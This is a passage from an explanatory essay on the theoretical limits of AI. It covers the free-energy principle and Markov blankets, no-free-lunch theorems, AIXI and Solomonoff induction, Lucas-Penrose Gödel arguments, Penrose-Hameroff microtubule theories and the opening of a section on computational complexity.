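To say that a thing models its surroundings, we must first define the boundary between them. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside. Once we know the blanket's state, the outside gives no further information about the inside. Skin is a rough example, since air temperature normally affects the internal organs only through the skin.

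The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of statistical models. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) argue that Friston's followers mistook this property of models for a property of the systems being modelled. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help scientists calculate, from "Friston blankets", which supposedly mark the real boundary of an organism or a mind. The success of Pearl blankets does not show that Friston blankets exist, and anyone who relies on real boundaries needs philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

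*The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply, argues that both kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that researchers can use the principle as a modelling tool without taking its blankets literally. That position is workable, but anyone who adopts it can no longer cite the mathematics to settle where a mind ends, which was the use Bruineberg and colleagues objected to.

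Other critics doubt that the assumptions hold even mathematically. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found a counterexample to a central step in the original argument, though they did not conclude that the general idea was worthless. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined the simplest systems they could, with weak connections and linear equations. Even there, the assumptions required a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. Three of the four researchers also helped to write *Designing Ecosystems*, so this criticism did not come from outsiders. The skin example is also imperfect, because X-rays and gravity act on neurons directly.

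Defenders have responded by loosening the definition of a blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a result that essentially all systems have blankets as their number of variables grows, provided that the blankets can be "soft" and let some influence through. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to treating blankets as fixed, and proposes blankets that move and change as the matter inside them is replaced. These changes may well repair the mathematics, but they also give some support to Bruineberg and colleagues' remark that critics can see the principle as a moving target. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one is very little evidence that a system is alive or intelligent.

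### Where the preferences come from

In the example of the person in bed, raising the preference for warmth from 0.55 to 0.67 reversed the decision. The formula for G does not determine which number is right, and in an artificial agent the designers usually choose it.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compares four ways of specifying agents' preferences in a world of nine squares. Agents with "soft" goals, which left some preference for outcomes other than the target, did better when they had no intermediate goals. When agents did have intermediate goals, "hard" preferences for exact targets gave a further advantage. All the agents minimised the same kind of quantity, but their success still depended on the preferences their designers gave them.

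Friston and colleagues reply that an agent's preferences are part of its model of what kind of thing it is. In animals, evolution supplies many of these preferences. Ordinary reward is then a special case in which the agent has a precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and hardly any preference about the rest. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) adds that a standard reinforcement learner has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward function is correct, because the function lies outside its reasoning.

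Combining goals and beliefs in one model may be convenient for engineers, but it does not explain why an agent should have one goal rather than another. The dopamine theories did not explain this either, since they took reward as given.

### What its supporters conclude about AI

Friston and colleagues expect principles like these to lead to AI beyond human level. Most of them worked at VERSES, a company that develops active-inference systems, so they had a commercial interest in the forecast. They describe current AI systems as general-purpose optimisers and say that optimisation "is not the same as intelligence". In their view, an intelligent machine would use optimisation to improve its beliefs about the causes of its data. It would keep track of its own uncertainty and ask people questions out of curiosity.

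They also think that superintelligence, and perhaps even AGI, will come from networks of people and machines that share parts of their models. Their roadmap gave a timeframe of one year for "sophisticated" intelligence, the stage they equate with AGI, and eight years for a planetary network. The one-year timeframe has passed, even counting from the revised version of January 2024.

Evidence on performance is much more modest. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active-inference agents often match classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but the comparisons it cites come from 2018 to 2021. Most practical agents still depend on an explicit model of their world, and many have to plan ahead to evaluate their options. *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a game similar to Pong as a test meant to take active inference beyond simple environments, with evaluations covering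 more than 10,000 simulated agents. Results at this scale show that the design works, but they give little indication of whether it would reach general intelligence sooner than other methods.

### Does the principle set a bound on intelligence?

It does not. F is called a bound because it cannot fall below the surprise, and the surprise depends on the model. If the person who saw the wet grass had also known that heavy clouds raised the chance of rain to 0.8, wet grass would have had a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30 nats. Better knowledge lowers the minimum value of F, and the principle does not limit how much a creature can know.

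The free-energy principle also does not separate brains from machines. Isomura and colleagues based their prediction on a proof that the cost function of a standard type of artificial network has the same form as variational free energy. Such networks already minimise free energy, so either they already do what intelligence requires, or they lack something that the principle does not specify.

The claim that superintelligence needs a network of agents comes closest to a restriction, since it would count against a single giant machine. But Friston and colleagues support it mainly by observing that intelligent things in nature tend to consist of simpler intelligent parts. They do not derive it from the formula for F, and a single machine could also have many interacting parts. They do mention one physical limit, the minimum energy that any system must use to update its beliefs. This is thermodynamic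 energy, measured in joules, and is separate from variational free energy despite the similar name. The limit applies to brains and computers alike.

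## Can one optimiser be good at every task?

Good and bad learners can both count as minimising free energy, so the free-energy principle does not help to rank them. The no-free-lunch theorems and the theory of universal AI do compare learners across all tasks. The theorems show that no method is better than any other on average, while the theory describes an agent that no other agent can beat on average. Both are correct, because they average over problems in different ways. The dispute is over which average, if either, suits the world that people and machines face.

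### Eight ways to fill three boxes

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. A problem here is a function that gives each candidate solution a score, and a search method can find a candidate's score only by trying it.

A small example shows why this holds. Three boxes, a, b and c, each contain either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill them. A searcher may open two boxes to look for a 1.

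| Contents of a, b, c | Opens a, then b | Opens c, then a |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | fails | fails |
| 001 | fails | succeeds |
| 010 | succeeds | fails |
| 011 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 100 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 101 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 110 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 111 | succeeds | succeeds |

Both searchers succeed in six cases, as does any other searcher who never opens the same box twice. Whichever boxes the searcher chooses, the first contains 0 in four of the eight cases and the second contains 0 in two of those four, so the search fails in only two cases. Using the contents of the first box to choose the second doesn't help, because across all eight cases the contents of one box give no information about the others.

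Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning in 1996. If a learner has seen that a and b both contain 0, c could still contain either 0 or 1, so any prediction about c is right in one case and wrong in the other. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner is exactly 50% accurate on examples it has not seen.

The theorem about search has some consequences that look absurd. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two methods of finding the lowest point of a landscape, one that steps downhill and one that steps uphill. Over all possible landscapes, the uphill method wins as often as the downhill one when each win is weighted by its size.

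### When some problems are likelier than others

The equality depends on giving every function the same weight. Suppose the filling 001 never occurs and the other seven are equally likely. The searcher who opens a and then b succeeds in 6 of the 7 cases, and the one who opens c and then a succeeds in 5.

Wolpert states this in a general form using two lists of numbers. One gives a method's performance on each function, and the other gives the probability of each function occurring in the world. The method's expected performance is the inner product of the lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A method does well when it performs best on the functions that are most likely to occur.

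Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods tie only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed in this way if shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. The fillings 100, 010 and 001 form such a set, and any searcher finds the 1 within two looks in two cases out of three. If 001 is removed, opening a and then b always finds the 1. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of fillings are closed under permutation, and Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property.

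*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that for functions of a continuous quantity, such as temperature, the theorems hold only in a few extreme cases of no practical importance. The theorems still matter because a digital computer can try only a finite list of values, but the result shows how much they rely on each value's score being unrelated to the scores of nearby values.

### Is the real world simple enough to learn?

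*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the most developed case that real problems are learnable. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can produce a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The chance that any program is at least 20 bits shorter is less than 1 in 500,000.

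If every way of labelling a set of examples is equally likely, nearly all labellings look like the results of coin tosses. Goldblum and colleagues proved that on a large dataset with random labels, no classifier of limited size is likely to do appreciably better than guessing. They then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets. Most of these sets of labels shrank to well below their original length, which random labels would not have done.

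Structure of this kind would be of little use to a general learner if it differed from field to field. To test this, the researchers took a type of network designed for images and gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links. They laid the numbers out as pixels, although the pictures had no spatial meaning. The network still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of its solutions accounted for most of its success. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave number sequences exponentially lower probability as the formulas needed to generate them grew longer. Untrained networks with random settings also produced simpler sequences than chance would.

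A bias towards simple answers is an inductive bias that seems to be useful in many fields. When a task does need a specialist learner, a program can choose one automatically. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could pick the best of 100 million learners by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples. With a probability above 99%, the chosen learner's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The program and its specialists would together form one general learner.

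The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues comes from datasets that people chose to collect, usually because they expected to find a pattern, so it does not show that one learner could handle every problem in nature. The researchers also point out that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, does a bounded amount of computing for each input and fails on some simple recursive problems. But general intelligence only requires success over a very wide range of tasks, and their results make that look achievable for a single learner.

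### Wolpert's own reading

Wolpert agrees that nobody has to believe all functions are equally likely. He uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods. To escape the theorems, he argues, people must show that the world departs from uniformity in a direction that favours their method, not just that it isn't uniform. If the filling that never occurred were 010 instead of 001, for example, the searcher who opens c and then a would do better. If one averages over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to functions, every method ties again.

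Wolpert's best example is cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learning methods on held-out data and choosing the one that does best. Over all possible problems, a scientist who chose the method that did worst would do just as well. No scientist would do this, yet according to Wolpert nobody has formally stated the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation the better choice. An appeal to simplicity does not refute the theorems, because it assumes that functions with short programs are more likely.

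Wolpert agrees with Goldblum and colleagues about the mathematics. Goldblum and colleagues think the theorems should play no part in designing learning systems, because the theorems' assumptions are so far from reality. Wolpert thinks the theorems show that everyone relies on an assumption nobody has justified. He is right that justifying it by past success would be circular, which is David Hume's problem of induction. But human learners rely on the same assumption. The theorems apply to any learner, whether it is made of neurons or silicon, so they cannot rule out machines having an ability that people have.

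### A learner that considers every program

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to weight functions by simplicity instead of weighting them all equally. His method treats every program as a hypothesis about what produces the data, and gives a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2^−L. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about 1 in 1,000 and a 20-bit program about 1 in 1,000,000. As data arrive, Bayes' rule removes the programs that would have produced something else.

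Suppose a 100-bit program produces a string of 0s and 1s, and the learner always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. The learner will make at most 100 mistakes, however long the string is. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was on the wrong digit. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2^−100, because the correct program has that weight and is never eliminated.

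Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action in AIXI. AIXI weights every computable environment by simplicity, updates the weights as it observes the results of its actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose an agent has ten presses to divide between two buttons, and only two environments are possible. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both. The right button gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. If A has a 3-bit program and B a 5-bit program, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.2.

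- always pressing left: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- pressing right once, then whichever button is better: 0.8 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) + 0.2 × 10 = 5.6

The agent tries the right button. If it had only one press, it would choose left, since 0.5 is more than 0.2. Active inference has a separate term for information gain, whereas AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward later than it gives up now.

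The Legg-Hutter score, which Hutter devised with Shane Legg, uses the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, but as Genewein and colleagues explain, no agent could get the highest reward in every environment. For example, an agent might face two doors that lock behind whoever goes through them. In one world the left door leads to lasting reward and the right door to none, and in an equally simple world the doors are swapped. An agent that chooses well in one world must choose badly in the other. A specialist can also beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks, though AIXI overtakes it if the set becomes broad enough. AIXI's high score is consistent with the no-free-lunch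 theorems because it comes from an average that gives simple environments more weight.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) describes the theory as apparently the first sound and complete mathematical account of rational intelligence. He reports that an approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. These are small games, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has not been the main source of progress in modern AI.

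### What is wrong with AIXI

No computer can run AIXI. Weighting the programs correctly requires determining which of them will eventually produce the observed data, and no algorithm can identify all the programs that run for ever without producing anything more. Programs that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computing, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. One fix is to give less weight to slow programs as well as long ones, which makes the calculation possible but still impractical.

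Genewein and colleagues think it is more promising to train a large network to predict data from very many sources. In principle, the network could come to approximate Solomonoff's predictor without listing the programs. They regard this as some theoretical support for how companies now train language models, but accept that the argument is incomplete.

The choice of programming language is a more awkward problem, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This matters little for prediction in the long run, since any universal language can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length. For the 100-bit program in the example, a 50-bit interpreter would raise the maximum number of mistakes from 100 to about 150.

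A predictor sees the next piece of data whatever it believes, but an agent that acts has no such protection, because its beliefs can keep it away from the evidence that would correct them. Suppose another language takes 10 bits to describe environment B instead of 5, and still takes 3 for A. B's probability falls to 1 in 129. Trying the right button is now worth about 4.54 over ten presses, less than the 5 from always pressing left, so the agent never tries it and never finds out if the real environment is B.

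In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how bad this can get by constructing languages in which the simplest worlds withhold all future reward after any departure from a fixed routine. AIXI then follows the routine, however foolish, for as long as it brings in a little reward. Even though Hutter invented AIXI, they concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective, since it depends on a language that nobody has a principled way to choose. Genewein and colleagues suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that experience helps determine the language. This may well be good engineering, but it gives up on a standard that is independent of anyone's idea of what is interesting.

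AIXI also cannot represent itself. It considers only computable environments, and an environment that contained AIXI would not be computable, so it treats itself as standing outside the world. If two AIXI agents played against each other, neither would consider the true description of its opponent. One repair uses "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle, and that answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. According to Genewein and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about, using a class of environments that can include other universal agents. This repairs the definition of an ideal agent, but the problem of running one on a real computer remains.

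Even if AIXI were computable and everyone agreed on which programming language to use, it might maximise the wrong measure. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of at most 2^−1000, so succeeding in any single world as complicated as ours barely changes an agent's score. The measure could include only tasks that matter to people, but Genewein and colleagues warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs. AIXI is therefore an upper limit on one measure of intelligence, and a machine that scored far below it could still outperform people at everything they do.

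### Are people general?

The no-free-lunch theorems also came up in the December 2025 exchange between Hassabis and LeCun, who calls human generality an illusion. Hassabis accepted the theorems' practical point, that finite systems must specialise, but denied that this makes people narrow. According to The Decoder, he found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

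This is good evidence of breadth, since evolution cannot have selected anyone for designing airliners. It is weaker evidence of breadth in any single brain, because thousands of people built the 747 using knowledge accumulated over centuries. LeCun's own evidence includes Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still cannot do what any cat can. The paradox is a reason not to treat intellectual feats as the whole of intelligence, but it does not show that people are specialists, since they can do both calculus and physical tasks such as climbing a tree.

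Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* covers an argument that human beings are paradigm cases of general intelligence, and that we can recognise such cases without an exact boundary. The no-free-lunch theorems support this use of "general", because they show that no learner can be good at every possible function. If the word required that, it would not distinguish a person from a calculator.

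In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system can reach a high level of skill at almost any task if its designers supply enough built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two players with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

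Solomonoff's learner would also do well on data efficiency, since it makes the fewest mistakes on average. But Chollet requires the range of tasks to be stated, whereas Legg and Hutter include every computable task. Chollet's definition fits human beings better, because a learner can be general over the tasks people face without being general over all of mathematics. It also explains why someone might not call a very capable system AGI. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, told an audience that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

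LeCun has since helped to propose a replacement for AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI should aim for superhuman performance through specialisation. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to learn to outperform people at any important human skill, and to take on tasks that people cannot do. This is a more demanding goal than matching people. A system that met it could learn a very wide range of tasks, including new ones, so it would still count as generally intelligent in the ordinary sense.

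The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as one system. A learner that trains a separate specialist for each job could count as one general system or as a way of producing many narrow ones. Fast Company (2025) interprets LeCun's point as practical advice that laboratories should work on specific things AI can do in the real world and bring those to market. A company could accept that advice and still believe that general intelligence is possible.

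## Do Gödel's theorem or quantum physics put the mind beyond computers?

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to brains and computers alike, but John Lucas, a philosopher, and Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, argue that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits every computer but not the human mind. Penrose concludes that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, and he looks for it in the quantum behaviour of structures inside neurons.

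### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, exact enough that a computer could check each step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system able to do simple arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove.

Gödel also showed how to construct such a statement, G, for a given system. G is a claim about whole numbers, but numbers can serve as codes for statements and proofs. Decoded, G means "this statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove, by checking that proof, that G is provable. This contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

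This reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. The usual systems of arithmetic can prove that conditional statement themselves, but they cannot prove their own consistency, because the two proofs together would give a proof of G. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and much of the dispute depends on it.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

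1. A machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician is not that machine. The same reasoning works against every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

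One reply is to add G to the machine's axioms, but Lucas answers that this makes a different machine with its own G. Programming the machine to keep adding such statements forever doesn't help either, because the program needs a finite rule for producing them, and the system that includes this rule has its own G. Alan Turing had objected that a person who wins this way beats only one machine at a time. That is enough for Lucas, because he is asking whether any single machine could be the same as a mind, not whether minds are better than machines.

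Lucas is right that adding axioms does not solve the machine's problem. But if a computer is given the rules of another system and told that the system is consistent, it can construct that system's G and conclude that G is true, just as the mathematician does with the machine. The computer fails only with its own G. To show that people are different, Lucas would have to show that they succeed with their own G, and nobody has written down a formal system that describes a human being.

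Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that such a system might be too complex for anyone to construct its G. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help construct it. But they would still need a reason to believe that the system was consistent.

C. H. Whiteley gave an example of a similar limit in people: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that this is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This does not show that everyone else has a different kind of mind from his.

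### Can people know that they are consistent?

Step 3 is the weakest, because the mathematician can see only that if the machine is consistent, G is true. Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but he used assumptions from outside the system. People cannot step outside their own minds in the same way, and any outside assumptions would have to be consistent too.

Lucas replies that people must assume their own consistency to think at all, and that they can resolve to remove any contradictions they find. But an unavoidable assumption can still be false. Programmers could also give a machine the same assumption and a routine for removing contradictions.

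The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own G, so Gödel's theorem does not limit it. Lucas objects that such a machine would assert anything, whereas people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". However, a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time, as in Lucas's own example of informal set theory, which turned out to be contradictory even though the mathematicians who relied on it had not asserted everything.

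Hutter thinks the mistake is to treat minds, human or machine, as infallible deductive systems. A computer can follow its program exactly while the program produces guesses that it later withdraws. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved conjectures and drops any that lead to contradictions. Lucas answered that its rules for doing so would be definite, so Gödel's method would still apply. That doesn't follow, because Gödel's theorem is about systems that never take back a proof. The beliefs Rogers's machine finally settles on need not match the theorems of any formal system, and step 1 assumes that they do.

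### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His simpler version concludes that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a false result. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) notes that none of them disputed this conclusion. They could accept it and still hold that the mind works by algorithm, because mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to recognise it as sound. Gödel himself concluded only, in 1951, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable.

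Penrose finds an unrecognisable algorithm far-fetched. It would have to deal with mathematics that made no difference to our ancestors' survival, so natural selection would not have favoured it. He thinks selection could more easily have favoured a general ability to understand. His argument is a good objection to a mathematical algorithm written into the genes, but a poor one to a general learning algorithm that acquires mathematics from teachers and books.

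Penrose adds that AI researchers know their training methods even when they don't understand the resulting program, and that they could in principle work out a formal system from those methods. But knowing how a program learned isn't enough to tell whether all its conclusions are true. Much of his case against learning machines depends on a long argument that a computational procedure could remove the remaining errors.

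Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, drew attention to another argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which he found more interesting. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof available to human beings.
2. People trust their methods of proof, so on this supposition they must accept that F is sound. They must also accept F′, which is F plus the statement that F contains all their methods.
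3. If F′ is sound, its Gödel statement is true and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But people have just worked out that this statement is true on the supposition in step 1, and F′ ought to contain any such reasoning.
5. This is a contradiction, so there is no such F.

Chalmers thinks the fault is in step 2. He argues that any reasoner who is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction, whether or not it is a machine. If so, the contradiction is no evidence against step 1. Penrose replies that this problem disappears if the reasoner only claims that particular computations will never stop. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, suspects that the argument needs a notion of truth that covers every statement, including statements about truth itself. Such a notion produces contradictions by itself, as in "this sentence is not true". The usual ways of restricting it either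 break Penrose's reasoning or require further assumptions.

Real mathematicians also make mistakes. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, pointed to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879 and not refuted until 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument is about what they could perceive in principle. His argument is then about an ideal that no brain fully meets, rather than about brains. He accepts that real mathematicians might conceivably be computational even if the ideal is not, but asks how they could then recognise and approach it. But programs can approach uncomputable ideals, as the approximations to AIXI do.

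### Why Penrose needs new physics

Penrose believes that physical laws govern the brain. If human understanding is uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must be too, and he does not find one in established physics. In quantum theory, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states. Computers can calculate how a superposition changes over time. When someone measures the object, it takes on one of the states at random, with probabilities that computers can also calculate.

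Penrose thinks current theory describes this last step badly. In his view, superpositions end by themselves, without an observer. An object in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways, and he argues that this combination is unstable. Its lifetime is roughly

lifetime ≈ ħ ÷ E

where ħ is a constant of quantum theory (about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Larger objects have a larger E, so their superpositions end sooner. Penrose calls this objective reduction and suggests that an uncomputable law might determine which state survives.

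Penrose admits that nobody has found this law and that his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable are far from conclusive. Other physicists have proposed very similar schemes in which the choice is purely random.

Penrose's argument also requires the new physics to go far beyond ordinary computation. Turing described an imaginary machine with an "oracle" that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. This machine could solve uncomputable problems, but Gödel's reasoning applies to it too, and to a long series of machines with stronger oracles. Penrose accepts that the missing theory must go beyond all of these machines. It seems more likely that the argument is flawed, since it would rule out so many exact laws for a mathematician's brain, computable or not.

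### Microtubules

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that objective reduction happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for carrying material around them. Microtubules are built from a protein called tubulin, which can change shape. In their proposal, tubulins in thousands of neurons enter a shared superposition of shapes, which ends when enough mass has shifted. The surviving pattern then changes the strength of many connections between neurons at once. They call the process orchestrated objective reduction because they think biological processes tune it.

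Liver cells also have microtubules, but Penrose responds that those in neurons are parallel and mostly stable, while those in other cells usually spread out from a centre and keep growing and shrinking. When Stanley Klein asked how a superposition could pass from one neuron to the next, Penrose had no comparable answer and agreed that this was a fundamental problem.

A further problem is that superpositions in the brain may not last long enough to affect what neurons do. When molecules collide with an object in a superposition, they carry away information about its state, and the superposition soon becomes indistinguishable from ordinary uncertainty about which state the object is in. In 2000, Max Tegmark estimated that this process, called decoherence, would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules and even less in whole neurons. Neurons take milliseconds to act, about ten billion times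 longer than the microtubule estimate.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in the proposal. They estimated that the proposed one would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still ten to a hundred times shorter than a millisecond, but argued that the cell's energy supply could extend it. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) develops this idea by comparing the brain to a laser, which produces orderly light at room temperature when it has enough power. The comparison shows that warm objects can sustain some kinds of quantum order, but not that neurons sustain the kind Penrose needs.

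### What the experiments found

Roeloffs and Tuszynski review recent experiments on tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. In one experiment, researchers added a substance that drains the absorbed energy and dims the glow. They calculated from the dimming that the energy spread about 6.64 nanometres through a microtubule. This is further than the standard theory predicts, but only about the size of one tubulin unit.

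In another experiment, isolated tryptophan re-emitted 12.4% of the light it absorbed, while microtubules re-emitted between 15.7% and 19.5%. Roeloffs and Tuszynski take this as evidence of a collective quantum effect. They connect it with superradiance, in which molecules emit light together and faster than they would separately. They write that superradiant emission takes about 0.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and disturbance by heat takes about 10, so the light escapes before heat can interfere.

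| Process | Approximate time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark's estimate for microtubules | 10⁻¹³ |
| Superradiant emission | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Disturbance by heat | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Longest quantum states reported in microtubules | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Estimate by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Activity of a neuron | 10⁻³ or more |

Superradiance is therefore about as brief as the superpositions that Tegmark allowed. Even the longest-lived states would have to last 200,000 times longer to reach a millisecond. Penrose wrote that an earlier model of superradiance in microtubules might not be enough for his purposes, because it lacked the type of quantum coherence his argument requires.

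Experiments with anaesthetics come closer to testing whether microtubules matter to the mind. In 2024, Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College gave male rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average than untreated ones to lose the reflex that turns them upright. This is some evidence that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules, but not that a quantum process is involved. Microtubules are transport tracks inside neurons, and a drug that alters them could change how neurons respond to an anaesthetic without any quantum effect.

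### Quantum does not mean uncomputable

Quantum effects occur in the brain, since all chemistry depends on them. There is also good evidence that some organisms use more unusual quantum effects, for example when birds navigate by the Earth's magnetic field.

No one has proven that such effects matter for human thought. Roeloffs and Tuszynski cite work in which formulas borrowed from quantum theory predicted people's decisions under uncertainty better than classical formulas did. They rightly add that this does not require quantum processes in neurons. The formulas may describe the decisions without describing the mechanism, as in models of "as-if" optimisation.

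None of these experiments tests whether the brain does anything uncomputable, and a brain could work as a quantum computer without doing so. The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can simulate n qubits by keeping track of 2ⁿ numbers. That is 1,024 numbers for 10 qubits, about 10¹⁵ for 50, and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An algorithm for the simulation therefore exists, although running it could be hopelessly slow.

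Only the unknown law of collapse could make the Penrose-Hameroff process uncomputable, and some researchers sympathetic to the proposal now leave that law out of their theories. Roeloffs and Tuszynski write that a lack of experimental support has cast doubt on gravitational collapse, and they base their own theory on known physics.

Even if the law existed, it would rule out only computers, and Chalmers's reply about building other devices would still apply. Lucas himself allowed that people might one day build something so complex that it had a mind of its own, though he would then have stopped calling it a machine.

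## Is human-level learning too hard to compute?

Lucas and Penrose argued that no algorithm could match the human mind. A group led by cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest instead assumes that thinking is a form of computation, so an algorithm for it may exist. But the group claims to have proved that nobody could find it by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take too long. Their proof comes from complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

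### NP-hard problems

Suppose a host must choose her guests from 100 people. Each of her rules names three people, as in "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl", and the guest list must satisfy at least one part of every rule. Deciding whether such a list exists is a problem computer scientists call 3-SAT.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion per second would need 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. But if someone hands the host a list that works, she can confirm it in minutes.

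NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a yes answer if given the right evidence. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard because a computer can quickly translate any NP problem into rules like the host's.

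Nobody has proved that fast algorithms for NP-hard problems don't exist. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, and Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) notes that most researchers suspect they don't. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that this suspicion is correct.

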